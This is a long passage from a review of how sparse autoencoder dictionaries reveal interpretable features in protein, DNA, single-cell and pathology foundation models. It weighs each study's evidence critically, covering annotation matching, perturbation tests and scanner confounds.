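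Parsan and colleagues also tested whether their dictionary preserves the information needed to predict protein structure. ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from the activations of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. On 17 test proteins, its average error was 2.9 ångströms with only the activations of layer 36, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and 15.1 with no ESM-2 activations at all. Between 8 and 32 active features per residue were enough to recover most of the accuracy. The dictionary therefore retains structural information, but a dictionary whose features represent pieces of curves could do so too.

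### A label for every feature

Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the page that accompanies a preprint by Candido, Hayes and colleagues (2026), presents a protein dictionary, an SAE with 16,384 features for layer 60 of the largest ESMC model. A pipeline of AI agents compares each feature with existing entries in protein databases and writes a plain-language description of it. Biohub uses the features to organise the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins.

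*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses this dictionary. It identifies the agents as GPT-5 and gives the number of features in each category. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096), ligand-binding sites (2,984), domains (2,254) and membrane association (1,938). Disorder has 1,431 features and catalytic function has 1,189. The eleven categories with published counts cover 16,113 features, or 98% of the dictionary.

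Simon and Zou could label fewer than 20%. ESMC is a far larger model, but most of this difference must come from the labelling, because a pipeline that writes a description for every feature can't leave any unlabelled. *RumiFold* (2026), a system that combines protein folding with a language model, is a more informative comparison. Its SAEs have the same size and sparsity as Biohub's, and the evaluation compares their features with 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins, but only 13.7% of the features received a label. For an untrained dictionary the figure was 1.1%, so the matches are well above chance.

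*RumiFold* also compares dictionaries from before and after its model was trained further on the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. Of 69 concepts for active sites, the places where enzymes carry out their reactions, 13 had their own feature before this training and 19 had one after it. Only 7 had one in the ESMC activations that the system takes as input. Dictionaries thus seem to respond to what a model has learned, at least for concepts close to the training task.

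### What annotation matching can miss

An incomplete database lowers the scores of accurate features. Suppose a feature fires once in each of 100 proteins, always on a real example of some motif, but curators have annotated only 40 of those examples. Its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 1, for an F1 of 0.57. With only 30 annotated, the F1 would be 0.46 and the feature would count as unmatched, even though every firing was correct. *RumiFold*'s developers describe their scores as lower bounds for this reason. The gaps are large for short motifs, which are slow to identify by experiment. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of such motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025.

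Family memorisation, by contrast, makes features look better than they are. Members of a family share binding sites, domains and active sites, so a feature that only recognises the family at some conserved position can match the annotations for any of these. Testing on held-out proteins doesn't rule this out if their relatives were in the validation set, and Simon and Zou describe no step to keep relatives apart. A stricter test would leave out whole families, then check whether a feature for, say, zinc binding still fires on zinc-binding sites that evolved independently. The beta-lactamase helix feature would fail an equivalent test for helices.

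Labels can also sound right but be wrong, as with the two general beta-barrel features. Experts can review them, but this is slow. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that working out what individual features mean physically still depends heavily on experts doing it by hand. Adams and colleagues add that experts can only recognise known biology, so some of the interpretations in their own paper may be incomplete or mistaken.

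Other features may be hard to label because they depend on the protein's shape. Two residues can be far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. To look for features that follow the fold, Simon and Zou found the residue where each feature fires most strongly and averaged the feature's activation over its neighbours, first within two positions along the chain and then within 6 ångströms in space. They compared both averages with shuffled data across up to 100 proteins per feature. Some features followed the fold more than the sequence. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes the features in a dictionary of 10,240 for the same small ESM-2 in geometric terms.

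Models that predict the joint structure of several molecules represent this kind of information more explicitly, in their vectors for pairs of residues. PairSAE (Migliorini et al.) applies dictionaries to those vectors in Boltz-2, but it first compresses them into one summary per residue, so a feature specific to one contact between two residues may be lost.

Laboratory measurements provide a check that doesn't depend on the databases in the same way. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* starts with features that match known annotations, such as a kinase domain or an ATP binding site, and then changes single amino acids in the protein. Mutations that pushed a feature below its normal activation at more positions also caused a greater loss of function in experiments. The SAE was not trained on those experimental results. But ESM-2 already predicts the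 effects of mutations well, so almost any measure of how much a mutation disturbs its activations might correlate somewhat with loss of function. The result would be stronger evidence if annotated features predicted that loss better than equally active features without annotations.

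## What have dictionaries found in models of DNA and gene activity?

A protein model starts from a sequence that biologists already know to be a protein, whereas a DNA model starts from a sequence in which the genes aren't marked. Long stretches of the genome contain no genes, and most human genes consist of exons, which end up in the finished RNA message, separated by introns, which the cell cuts out. Dictionaries of DNA models nevertheless contain features that follow this layout. Models of gene activity are harder to judge. Many of their features match known groups of related genes, but the one large test of whether the features also capture which genes control which others gave a poor result.

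### The Evo 2 dictionary

Brixi and colleagues built their dictionary with Goodfire, an interpretability company, and released it with a preprint in February 2025. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that the study appeared in *Nature* a year later. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the team trained SAEs on several of the model's 32 layers and focused on layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting at first inspection. Features in other layers may well be harder to interpret.

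The training data were a billion activations, half from bacteria and other cells without a nucleus and half from gene-rich regions of 16 eukaryotes, the group that includes yeast, plants and animals. Simon and Zou had compared every feature of their protein dictionary with a fixed list of concepts. Brixi and colleagues instead started with a concept, compared each feature's activation inside and outside the stretches of DNA that carry it, and picked the feature with the clearest difference. This shows that some concepts have a good feature, but it doesn't measure how much of the dictionary is meaningful to a biologist.

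For exons and introns, they took 50 exon-rich segments of human chromosome 1 and gave each feature a score:

score = Σ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3)

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation at base i, and mᵢ is 1 if that base belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The score adds activation inside the concept and subtracts three times the activation outside it, so it is above zero only if more than three quarters of the feature's total activation is inside the concept. From the features that most often ranked in the top 20, Brixi and colleagues chose four by eye, one each for coding sequence, introns, exon starts and exon ends.

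Brixi and colleagues then calculated precision, recall and F1 for these four features on 1,000 human genes with at least five exons. They scored every base, so a feature could not get full credit for one hit per exon, as it could under Simon and Zou's domain-level recall. But they chose the targets partly to fit the features. For exon starts, the target was the first 25 bases of the exon, a window they chose after seeing where the feature fires. For exon ends, the target was only the last base.

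The exon-end feature is the more surprising of the two. Evo 2 processes DNA from left to right, so its vector for the last base of an exon doesn't depend on the intron that follows. A feature that fires there must reflect a prediction, based on the sequence so far, that the exon is about to end.

Brixi and colleagues used different searches for other concepts, and checked the results with varying strictness.

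| Concept | How they chose the feature | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Exons, introns and their boundaries | Score on 50 segments of chromosome 1, then inspection by eye | Precision, recall and F1 on 1,000 human genes |
| Frameshifts and premature stops | Change in activation at 100 mutated sites | Precision, recall and F1 on a separate 500 sequences |
| Protein helices and sheets | Highest average correlation across all *E. coli* genes | Average activation across the same genome |
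| Transcription factor motifs | Sharpness of the shared pattern in 1,000 human promoters, then inspection by eye | Resemblance to motifs in a database |
| Prophages | Largest difference in activation across 100 bacterial genomes | Average activation in prophages and in bacterial DNA of the same length |

Frameshifts are mutations that add or remove a base. The cell reads genes three bases at a time, so a single missing base changes how it reads everything after it. The feature that fires just after a frameshift comes from a second dictionary, which Goodfire and Arc trained only on eukaryotes. Its test is one of the cleaner ones in the table, because the sequences used to score the feature were not used to choose it.

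The helix and sheet features suggest that Evo 2 learned something about proteins from DNA alone. Brixi and colleagues marked the helices and sheets in predicted structures of *E. coli* proteins, then looked for features whose activation along the gene rose and fell with them. But the features they found were the best matches among 32,768 candidates on one genome. They might be responding to codons for amino acids that are common in helices, much as one ESM-2 feature predicted helices by detecting proline.

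Transcription factors are proteins that bind DNA and turn genes up or down. Each tends to bind a short sequence pattern called a motif. Brixi and colleagues collected the 31-base window around each place where a feature fired in human promoters, the regions just before genes begin. They kept features that fired in at least 50 promoters, discarded the most repetitive windows and averaged the rest into one pattern per feature. Several of these patterns closely resembled known motifs. This supports the claim that some features represent motifs, but the comparison doesn't measure how many known motifs have a feature or how many binding sites those features miss.

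### A feature for viral DNA

Researchers have examined the prophage feature most thoroughly. A prophage is viral DNA inserted into a bacterial genome. The feature fires on annotated prophages in *E. coli* and on CRISPR spacers, which are short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between copies of a repeated sequence as a record of past infections.

To test whether Evo 2 had memorised viral sequences, Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, and the feature fired as before. When they instead replaced every repeat with the same scrambled sequence, the feature stopped firing on the first two spacers only. When they gave each repeat a different scrambled sequence, the normal pattern disappeared. On this array, the feature seems to depend on the regular alternation of repeats and spacers, which the model can recognise after a couple of copies even if the repeat is scrambled. Brixi and colleagues'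 conclusion that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses is plausible, but the label "viral DNA" covers at least two different triggers.

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It fired cleanly inside the prophages in some genomes, but in others it gave a noisy background signal or fired in the wrong places. After smoothing and filtering, it reached an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained with labels on Evo 2's activations reached 0.680. The best conventional tool, geNomad, scored 0.11 higher than the network. Brixi and colleagues had used geNomad's annotations to find the feature.

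The feature is a mediocre prophage detector, but it is fairly strong evidence for the reading claim because the SAE learned the direction without labels and it performed nearly as well as a classifier trained for the task. Lindsey and colleagues also compared linear probes with small nonlinear networks on an easier task, distinguishing fragments of viral DNA from bacterial DNA. The nonlinear networks did only slightly better, whereas a large advantage would have counted against linear reading.

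Training the model also mattered. With fragments of about 8,000 bases, classifiers on Nucleotide Transformer's activations scored 0.951, compared with 0.583 for the same model with random weights. The second score is well above zero, so the architecture and the raw sequence make part of the distinction easy to detect even without training.

Brixi and colleagues' own demonstration of generalisation was less demanding. They used the exon and intron features to annotate a woolly mammoth gene. Evo 2's training data did not include the mammoth's genome, but it did include the African elephant's, and they derived the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant's.

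### Candidates and confirmed features

In a dictionary this large, some features will seem to match a concept by chance. If each of 32,768 features had a one-in-a-thousand chance of separating two groups of sequences by luck, about 33 would do so. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, a hackathon project from July, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) searched the Evo 2 dictionary for features linked to antibiotic resistance. They found two that fire more strongly on genes for resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotic. They call these candidate associations that still need independent validation, because they chose and displayed the features on the same data. The same caution applies to the helix and sheet features.

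Guntoro and colleagues also trained linear probes on the same layer. The macrolide probe separated macrolide resistance from four other kinds with a ROC-AUC of 0.994 on held-out genomes, so it scored a macrolide example above one of the others 99.4% of the time. For resistance genes in general, the ROC-AUC was 0.888 against other genes of similar length and composition. Linear probes could thus easily recover this information along a direction, even though the dictionary had only tentative features for it.

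They point out that the comparison was unfair to the dictionary, because the probes were trained on the target data while the SAE was trained on long stretches of ordinary genomes. On simulated reads of about 300 bases, the SAE's reconstruction error was roughly a quarter of the error from replacing every activation with zeros. A weak match in a dictionary may therefore reflect its training data.

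### Does it matter that Evo 2 is not a pure transformer?

A dictionary found readable features in layer 26 of Evo 2, which is a convolutional layer. Most evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from transformers, so the tendency to represent features as directions might depend on attention. The Evo 2 result makes it less likely that attention is essential.

The test is only partial, though. The dictionary describes the residual stream, which by layer 26 includes the output of attention layers. People also most often explain linear features in transformers by the residual stream, so a model without a residual stream would be a better test. Finally, these features all mark stretches of sequence. Evo 2's representation of how species are related, which Goodfire studied later in 2025, may not fit single directions as well.

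HyenaDNA is a small convolutional model with no attention, trained on the human genome. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) used an L1-trained SAE to expand the 256 dimensions of its third layer into 8,192 features. They compared these features with transcription factor binding sites on chromosome 14 from the motif database JASPAR. They labelled each base as inside or outside a site, counted a feature as active when its activation exceeded 0.15, and calculated precision and recall as Simon and Zou had done for proteins.

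The features that matched best had relatively high precision but varying recall, so when one fires, it is usually on the right motif, but it may miss many other copies. The clearest matches were with two motifs from the zinc finger class and one from the MADS-box class, which plays a part in muscle development. Other features respond to a single letter, such as cytosine. Finding them is a useful sanity check but not a discovery, because the model receives the letters as input.

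Recall may be low because the SAE split a motif among several features, or because HyenaDNA distinguishes contexts that JASPAR does not. JASPAR's genome-wide sites are also predictions from sequence, and a protein doesn't bind every stretch that resembles its motif. The comparison therefore shows that a feature can detect a pattern, but it provides little evidence about whether the model represents where proteins actually bind. Guan and colleagues also don't describe excluding chromosome 14 from the SAE's training data.

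### An atlas of gene activity

Geneformer and scGPT work on lists of genes from single cells, so their features activate on genes. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a TopK dictionary for every layer of both models, each four times as wide as the layer and with 32 features active at a time. After dead features were removed, Geneformer's 18 dictionaries had 82,525 features in total, an average of about 4,600 per layer, and scGPT's 12 had 24,527.

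To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it fires most strongly and checked them against five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. A feature matched a database entry if its genes shared that entry more often than expected by chance. For example, one feature in Geneformer's first layer fires most strongly on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes that are active when a cell prepares to divide. Between 45% and 59% of the features in each Geneformer layer had at least one match, compared with 29% to 34% in each scGPT layer. In Geneformer, the rate was highest in the first layer and lowest at layer 8, then partly recovered by layer 11.

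This is a much looser test than F1 on individual residues. A feature passes if its top genes share any one of thousands of labels, and genes that tend to be active together often do, because they work together. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that in AIDO.Cell, another single-cell transformer, about 64% of SAE features matched a Gene Ontology entry, but so did about 34% of the raw activations' coordinates. The SAE clearly helped, but scGPT's 31% looks less impressive next to that 34% baseline, though the models and methods differ.

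Kendiukhov also compared the features with the axes that singular value decomposition (SVD) finds. SVD finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Kendiukhov kept the first 50 axes in each Geneformer layer and called a feature aligned if its cosine with any of them exceeded 0.7. Only 189 of the 82,525 features were aligned. However, 50 axes could align with only a small part of a dictionary this size.

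Of the features that SVD missed, 52.5% matched a database entry, compared with 14.3% of those that aligned with SVD axes. The main axes of variation in Geneformer thus seem to be a poor guide to biology. They may instead reflect differences that affect many genes at once, such as how active a gene is overall.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, used SAEs to find both biological and technical signals in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. The three models encoded these signals differently. Technical signals come from how a laboratory prepared and measured the cells. Learning them helps models trained on data pooled from many laboratories predict the hidden entries.

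Kendiukhov's atlas would have trouble identifying features for a particular measurement method, because all five of its databases describe biology. Such a feature would either go unlabelled or, if the method favours certain genes, get a misleading biological label. Kendiukhov found that 95 to 98.5% of the unlabelled features tend to fire together with labelled ones. He adds that this may be nearly unavoidable, since each layer has only 6 to 12 groups of features that fire together, and these groups cover almost every feature.

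### The perturbation test

Two genes can be active together because one controls the other, or because something else controls both. Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's features distinguish these cases, using an experiment in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time in the human leukaemia cell line K562. The test covered 100 suppressed genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, a database of regulatory links drawn from published papers.

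For each suppressed gene, Kendiukhov ran 20 of the altered cells through Geneformer and noted which features at layer 11 changed significantly compared with untreated cells. If the model groups genes by what regulates them, suppressing a transcription factor should change features that activate on its target genes.

At least one Geneformer feature responded to the change in 92 of the 100 cases, with an average of 2.5 responding features. But the responding features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success.

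K562 is a single type of cell, so the dictionary might have lacked examples of other regulatory programmes. Kendiukhov therefore trained new dictionaries on a mixture of K562 and immune, kidney and lung cells. Five of the 48 transcription factors now passed at layer 11, and 0, 4 and 1 passed at the other three layers tested.

The rise from 3 to 5 means very little, because none of the original three was among the five, and a real signal should mostly have persisted when the training cells changed. With a 5% false-positive rate, we would also expect two or three of 48 to pass by chance, so both results are close to what we might see if the features held no information about specific targets.

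### Is the model, the dictionary or the benchmark at fault?

Kendiukhov blames the model, because Geneformer learned from snapshots of undisturbed cells, which show which genes are active together but seldom what caused the activity. An earlier study of attention in Geneformer and scGPT, which Kendiukhov cites, is consistent with this. It found that adding attention-based scores to simple facts about each gene did not improve predictions of the effects of suppressing genes.

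However, the multi-tissue control doesn't settle the matter, because it changed the SAE's training cells but not the method. If a TopK dictionary of this size tends to merge or split regulatory programmes, it will do so whichever cells it is trained on. Geneformer's dictionaries also failed to reconstruct 15 to 23% of the variance in its activations, and the missing information could be in that remainder. Linear probes trained on the original activations to recognise each transcription factor's targets would separate the two explanations. If the probes succeeded, that would show that the dictionary had missed information present in the activations.

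Researchers can also check a dictionary on simulated data, because they know exactly which variables produced the data. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, used such data to study when SAEs recover the true variables, then applied SAEs to real single-cell models. Researchers could also simulate data with known regulatory links and test whether an SAE finds those links in a model that has certainly learned them.

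The benchmark is also limited. TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory links, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and many of the links it lists come from other cell types and may be inactive in K562. The main results don't show the best score a model could get on this test. We could estimate it by applying the test directly to the measured gene activity and counting how many of the 48 transcription factors have changed genes that match TRRUST's list. If that count were also about three, no model could have done much better.

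An SAE is also poorly matched to this question because it lists what is present in one activation. "This is the last base of an exon" is a fact about a position, so it can appear there as a feature. "This factor controls that gene" is a relation that holds across cells, and a model could store it in the weights that turn one activation into the next without ever activating a feature for it. Nobody has run the equivalent test on Evo 2, whose motif features show where a transcription factor might bind but not which gene it would control. The gap between the two sets of results therefore reflects different tasks at least as much as different models, and the perturbation result is stronger evidence against claims that Geneformer understands regulation than against linear representation.

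## What have dictionaries found in pathology models?

Some dictionary features in pathology models closely follow a cell type or tissue pattern. It is harder to show that a feature reflects the tissue and not the way a laboratory prepared or scanned it. Researchers can check a DNA feature base by base, but a pathology model usually produces one embedding for a whole image tile. No database records what each tile contains, so researchers have built their own references from automated cell counts, gene activity and pathologists' drawings.

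### One vector for many cells

In a protein dictionary, "one feature, one concept" can mean that a feature fires only on zinc-binding residues. A pathology tile, however, contains many cells, so a feature for plasma cells (immune cells that make antibodies) might fire whenever one is present, in proportion to their number, or only when they lie next to a tumour. A pathologist could reasonably call any of these a single concept.

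Smith's colour-and-shape problem can also arise here, when two cell types usually appear in the same tiles. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, found a feature in Virchow2 that may be an example. It is the second most influential feature for a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes, and it fires on tiles where lymphocytes, another kind of immune cell, mix with tumour cells. When Kim and colleagues strengthened the feature and generated images from the result, both kinds of cell increased. These images could mean either that Virchow2 has a direction for the mixture or that the SAE merged separate directions for the two cell types.

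### Features that follow cell counts

Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied PLUTO, a model from their company, PathAI, in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*. They trained an L1 dictionary of 3,072 features on the model's 384-dimensional final embeddings of 1.1 million tiles, each 56 micrometres on a side. They then used another PathAI model to count five types of cell in tiles from breast, lung and prostate cancers, and looked for the feature that correlated best with each count.

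The features' best correlations with cell counts were 0.70 for plasma cells, 0.63 for lymphocytes, 0.38 for macrophages, 0.37 for cancer cells and 0.21 for fibroblasts. Squared, these give the share of variation in each count that the feature accounts for, which is about half for plasma cells and 4% for fibroblasts. The plasma cell feature had a correlation below 0.1 with each of the other four cell types. The embedding's best raw dimension for plasma cells had a correlation of 0.29, and its value also rose with the numbers of lymphocytes and macrophages.

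The SAE had eight times as many candidates to choose from, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Raw dimensions are still a weak baseline, and a linear probe trained on the cell counts would have been a better one.

These counts let us test whether the amount along a direction measures how much of the feature is present, a part of the linear representation hypothesis that we can't test with yes-or-no labels. The average number of plasma cells rose linearly with the feature's strength, while the other counts stayed level or fell. Some of this linearity may come from how the network summarises a tile. Attention takes weighted averages, so if every plasma cell contributes roughly the same vector, twice as many cells will give roughly twice the amount.

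The plasma cell feature first appeared in layer 10 of 12. In earlier layers, the feature that best matched plasma cells tracked lymphocytes more closely than plasma cells, perhaps because both cell types have dark nuclei. The final-layer feature also tracked plasma cells in melanomas and head and neck cancers from a different collection. The main weakness is that the reference counts come from software made by the same company as PLUTO, so the two models may share some mistakes. A 2025 workshop version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, adds that SAEs still do not give every feature a single meaning.

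### Gene activity as a reference

*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, is the closest thing pathology has to Swiss-Prot. It uses tissue sections on which a laboratory method called Xenium recorded the position of individual RNA molecules. Certain genes mark certain cells, so the RNA in a tile indicates which cell types it contains without anyone judging the image. The benchmark covers 52 cell identities in 112,056 tiles from 13 organs.

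Vilars and colleagues trained dictionaries on eight pathology models and three models of ordinary photographs. Wider models get larger dictionaries and so more chances of a lucky match, which is why they clustered each dictionary into 3,000 groups of similar features. They scored a group g against a cell identity s as follows:

score = ρ(g, s) − 3U(g, s)

Here ρ is the correlation across tiles, and U is a penalty for also correlating with other cell types. Suppose the maps of plasma cells and B cells correlate at 0.5, and a group correlates with plasma cells at 0.6. The group should then correlate with B cells at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 just because the two cell types occur together, so only a correlation above 0.3 adds to the penalty.

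Depending on the model, the 52 identities had 34 to 43 distinct best-matching groups without the penalty and 46 to 51 with it. A high correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that a feature represents one cell type, because the same group can be the best match for several types that occur side by side.

Vilars and colleagues also trained linear probes for 27 identities that appear in at least two sections. The probes' mean correlations over these identities ranged from 0.33 to 0.54 across the 11 models, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the best groups. The true gap may be wider, because the probes were tested on sections they had not trained on, whereas each best group was chosen from 3,000 using the same tiles that produced its score. The embeddings thus contain more linearly readable information about cell types than the dictionaries isolate, much as Guntoro and colleagues found for antibiotic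 resistance in Evo 2.

Hormone-producing cells in the pancreas are an exception. Groups from three pathology models scored 0.66 to 0.71 for these cells, while the pathology models' probes scored only 0.09 to 0.34. The cells form compact islands that are easy to see in a tile, and the probes may have been trained on too few sections with islands. The pathology models' groups averaged only 0.02 to 0.04 for mast cells and three other immune types. Vilars and colleagues suggest that many immune cells are too small and scattered to affect a tile's embedding much.

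The benchmark also qualifies Le and colleagues' conclusion that features correlated with cell counts are unique to pathology training. They had found only weak correlations in a model trained on ordinary photographs. All eight pathology models in the benchmark did score higher than the three photograph models (0.299 to 0.371 against 0.214 to 0.232), but both kinds tracked T cells, fat cells and ovarian carcinoma cells about equally well. Some of these features may represent general textures that happen to coincide with a cell type.

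### What pathologists recognise

Kim and colleagues trained a much larger dictionary, on more than 120 million tiles from 32 cancer types. It expands Virchow2's 1,280 dimensions into 40,960 features, and 30 active features per tile explain over 80% of the variance. Only about 10,000 features fire on more than one tile in a thousand. Two pathologists named features based on the tiles where each feature fires most strongly and on generated images in which the feature grew stronger. The names include dense lymphocytes, spindle cells and glandular structures.

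Kim and colleagues also compared features with gene activity at 18,582 spots in lymph node tissue from four patients. The pathologists had identified the most influential feature for detecting cancer as tumour cells. Its strongest correlation (0.49) was with PIGR, a gene active in epithelial tissue. This supports the pathologists' label, although "epithelial tissue" would fit the gene equally well.

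Qin and colleagues' dictionary for UNI2-h contains similar patterns, including striated muscle and the plate-like arrangement of liver cells. One feature associated with squamous lung cancer fires on keratin, and another associated with lung adenocarcinoma fires on glands. Pathologists use these same signs. But changing a single feature often altered other parts of the generated image too, so they edited images by changing whole patterns of features instead.

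*Histoscope* presents a tool for inspecting these dictionaries and a blinded test of whether pathologists see one concept in a feature. Two pathologists examined features of the model UNI on colorectal tissue. The software had classified each feature as having one meaning or several, based on how closely it matched a single diagnosis. The pathologists saw a single meaning in all 50 features classified as having one, but also in 32 of the 38 classified as having several. Most of those 32 represented a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnoses. Diagnostic labels are therefore a poor substitute for a list of visual concepts, and scoring a dictionary only against them will overstate how many of its features have several meanings.

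### Named features for Gleason grading

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, from pattern 3, with separate and well-formed glands, to pattern 5, where the glands have largely disappeared. In November, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, built a dictionary around these shapes. They divided each UNI2-h tile into 16 squares of about 32 micrometres and took one vector for each square from layer 18 of 24, so each vector mixes fewer cells than a whole-tile embedding does.

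A dictionary of 2,048 features was first trained without labels. It was then trained further, together with small linear classifiers, to predict where three pathologists had outlined each shape. This second step linked 69 features to six shapes.

| Shape | Named features | ROC-AUC | Features that favour this shape over the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 16 |
| Cribriform (sieve-like) glands | 24 | 0.899 | 20 |
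| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 10 |
| Cords of cells | 15 | 0.949 | 14 |
| Solid groups of cells | 12 | 0.943 | 3 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour) | 5 | 0.719 | 1 |

The ROC-AUC column shows how well the sum of each shape's features matches outlines by pathologists whose drawings were not used in training. Every shape needs several features, and only 3 of the 12 for solid groups respond most strongly to solid groups. The sum of all 12 still detects solid groups well because pathologists often drew solid groups and cords in the same places.

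The features transferred to new data without retraining. On biopsies from another hospital, the cribriform map reached a ROC-AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.822 for a conventional network trained on the same labels. The map's 95% interval is wide, from 0.723 to 0.984. On 101 tissue samples from another collection, the map for pattern 5 scored between 0.846 and 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists provided the reference labels.

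This is good evidence for the reading claim, since a sum of linear readouts with a cut-off detects the shapes in unfamiliar images. It is weaker evidence that UNI2-h has its own direction for cribriform glands, because the labels changed the dictionary's directions as well as naming them. The result is therefore closer to a set of linear probes than to a discovery by an unsupervised SAE.

### Scanner, stain and hospital

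Two hospitals can cut, stain and scan the same kind of tissue and produce visibly different images. Suppose a collection has 1,000 tumour tiles and 1,000 normal tiles, and hospital A supplied 900 of the tumour tiles but only 100 of the normal ones. A feature that fires on every tile from hospital A and no others would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.9 for tumour, even though it detects only the hospital and can't distinguish tumour from normal tiles within either one.

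Such a feature could still be a direction in the model, so it would not count against linear representation, but its name would be wrong. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) found weaknesses of this kind in all 20 models it tested. Kim and colleagues' dictionary has features for tissue folds, and switching them off repaired a classifier that had learned to rely on folds.

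Stain clearly shapes Le and colleagues' dictionary. Some of their tiles were stained with H&E, the standard pink and purple stain, and others with antibody stains that colour a chosen protein. Of the 3,072 features, 1,451 fired only on antibody stains, 374 only on H&E and 247 on both, judging by each feature's 100 strongest tiles. Not all of this is an artefact, because an antibody stain shows something different about the tissue. But a dictionary could easily contain two features for the same cells in different colours.

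Le and colleagues compared the average strength of their five cell-type features between one scanner model and all the others. The difference was close to zero by the last layer, which suggests that the scanner has little effect on those five features there. But the team had chosen them because they tracked cell counts, so the test doesn't show that the other features are unaffected by the scanner. The images from different scanners also showed different tissue, which could hide a scanner effect or create the appearance of one.

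Scanning the same tissue on several machines removes that problem. Zafeiriou and colleagues used 323 prostate biopsies, each scanned on Leica, Grundium and Hamamatsu scanners. On tumour tissue, the named features made up 38% of the total activation on the first two scanners but 31% on the Hamamatsu. The grades also matched one pathologist's less closely on the Hamamatsu, with agreement of 0.66 compared with about 0.8 on the other two, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network that used the UNI2-h vectors directly also lost accuracy on the Hamamatsu scans, so the drop probably starts in UNI2-h.

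Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to find and remove scanner features. They used 8,141 samples of prostate tissue, each imaged under two scanner set-ups. They trained a dictionary of 3,840 features on the model H0-mini, then trained a linear classifier to tell the set-ups apart and ranked the features by their weights in the classifier. The features with the largest weights often fired on the same tissue under both set-ups, but more strongly under one. Scanner information thus seems to lie partly in how strongly ordinary tissue features fire, and not only in separate scanner features that researchers could delete.

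Witte and colleagues trained a model on dataset A to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. They tested it on A, on dataset B, and on four variants of A that were prepared or scanned differently. Removing features helped only slightly.

| Input to the classifier | ROC-AUC on A and B | ROC-AUC on the four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
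| Without the 256 features most typical of B | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| Without the 3,500 features most typical of B | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The last row has the best result on unfamiliar data, but that result is hard to interpret. The features were ranked from most typical of B to most typical of A, so the 340 that remain are the most typical of A. They may do well because all four unfamiliar sets are variants of A. A classifier with fewer inputs may also overfit less. Keeping 340 randomly chosen features instead would help separate these explanations.

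All of Witte and colleagues' images come from one internal collection, so the experiment tests the effects of scanners and slide preparation, not differences between hospitals. Hospital differences are harder to isolate, because researchers can scan a slide twice but rarely have the same tissue prepared from scratch at two hospitals. They can instead check whether a feature still predicts its concept within each hospital. This check would be useful for Kim and colleagues' most novel result, a feature for cells that bulge into the gland like hobnails. The feature's strength correlates at 0.33 with mutations in the gene EGFR across 530 lung cancer patients. EGFR mutations are more common in some populations than in others, so differences between hospitals' patients could account for part of this correlation. Kim and colleagues say the finding needs validation in independent groups of patients.

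### Microscopy and radiology

Cell microscopy experiments include control samples, which can be used to partly correct for such confounds. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* describes a different dictionary method, Iterative Codebook Feature Learning, applied after whitening, which rescales the activations so that the controls vary equally in every direction. This reduces the influence of directions along which the controls already differ a lot, perhaps because of the day of the experiment. The method recovered cell types and genetic changes. But whitening changes the angles between directions, so the features are not necessarily directions that an SAE would find in the original space.

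A radiology study used a network with random weights as a control, which would be useful in pathology too. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained dictionaries on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images. The dictionaries explained up to 94.1% of the variance for BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and up to 91.5% for the same network with random weights, even though the random network's embeddings were of little use for recognising anatomy.

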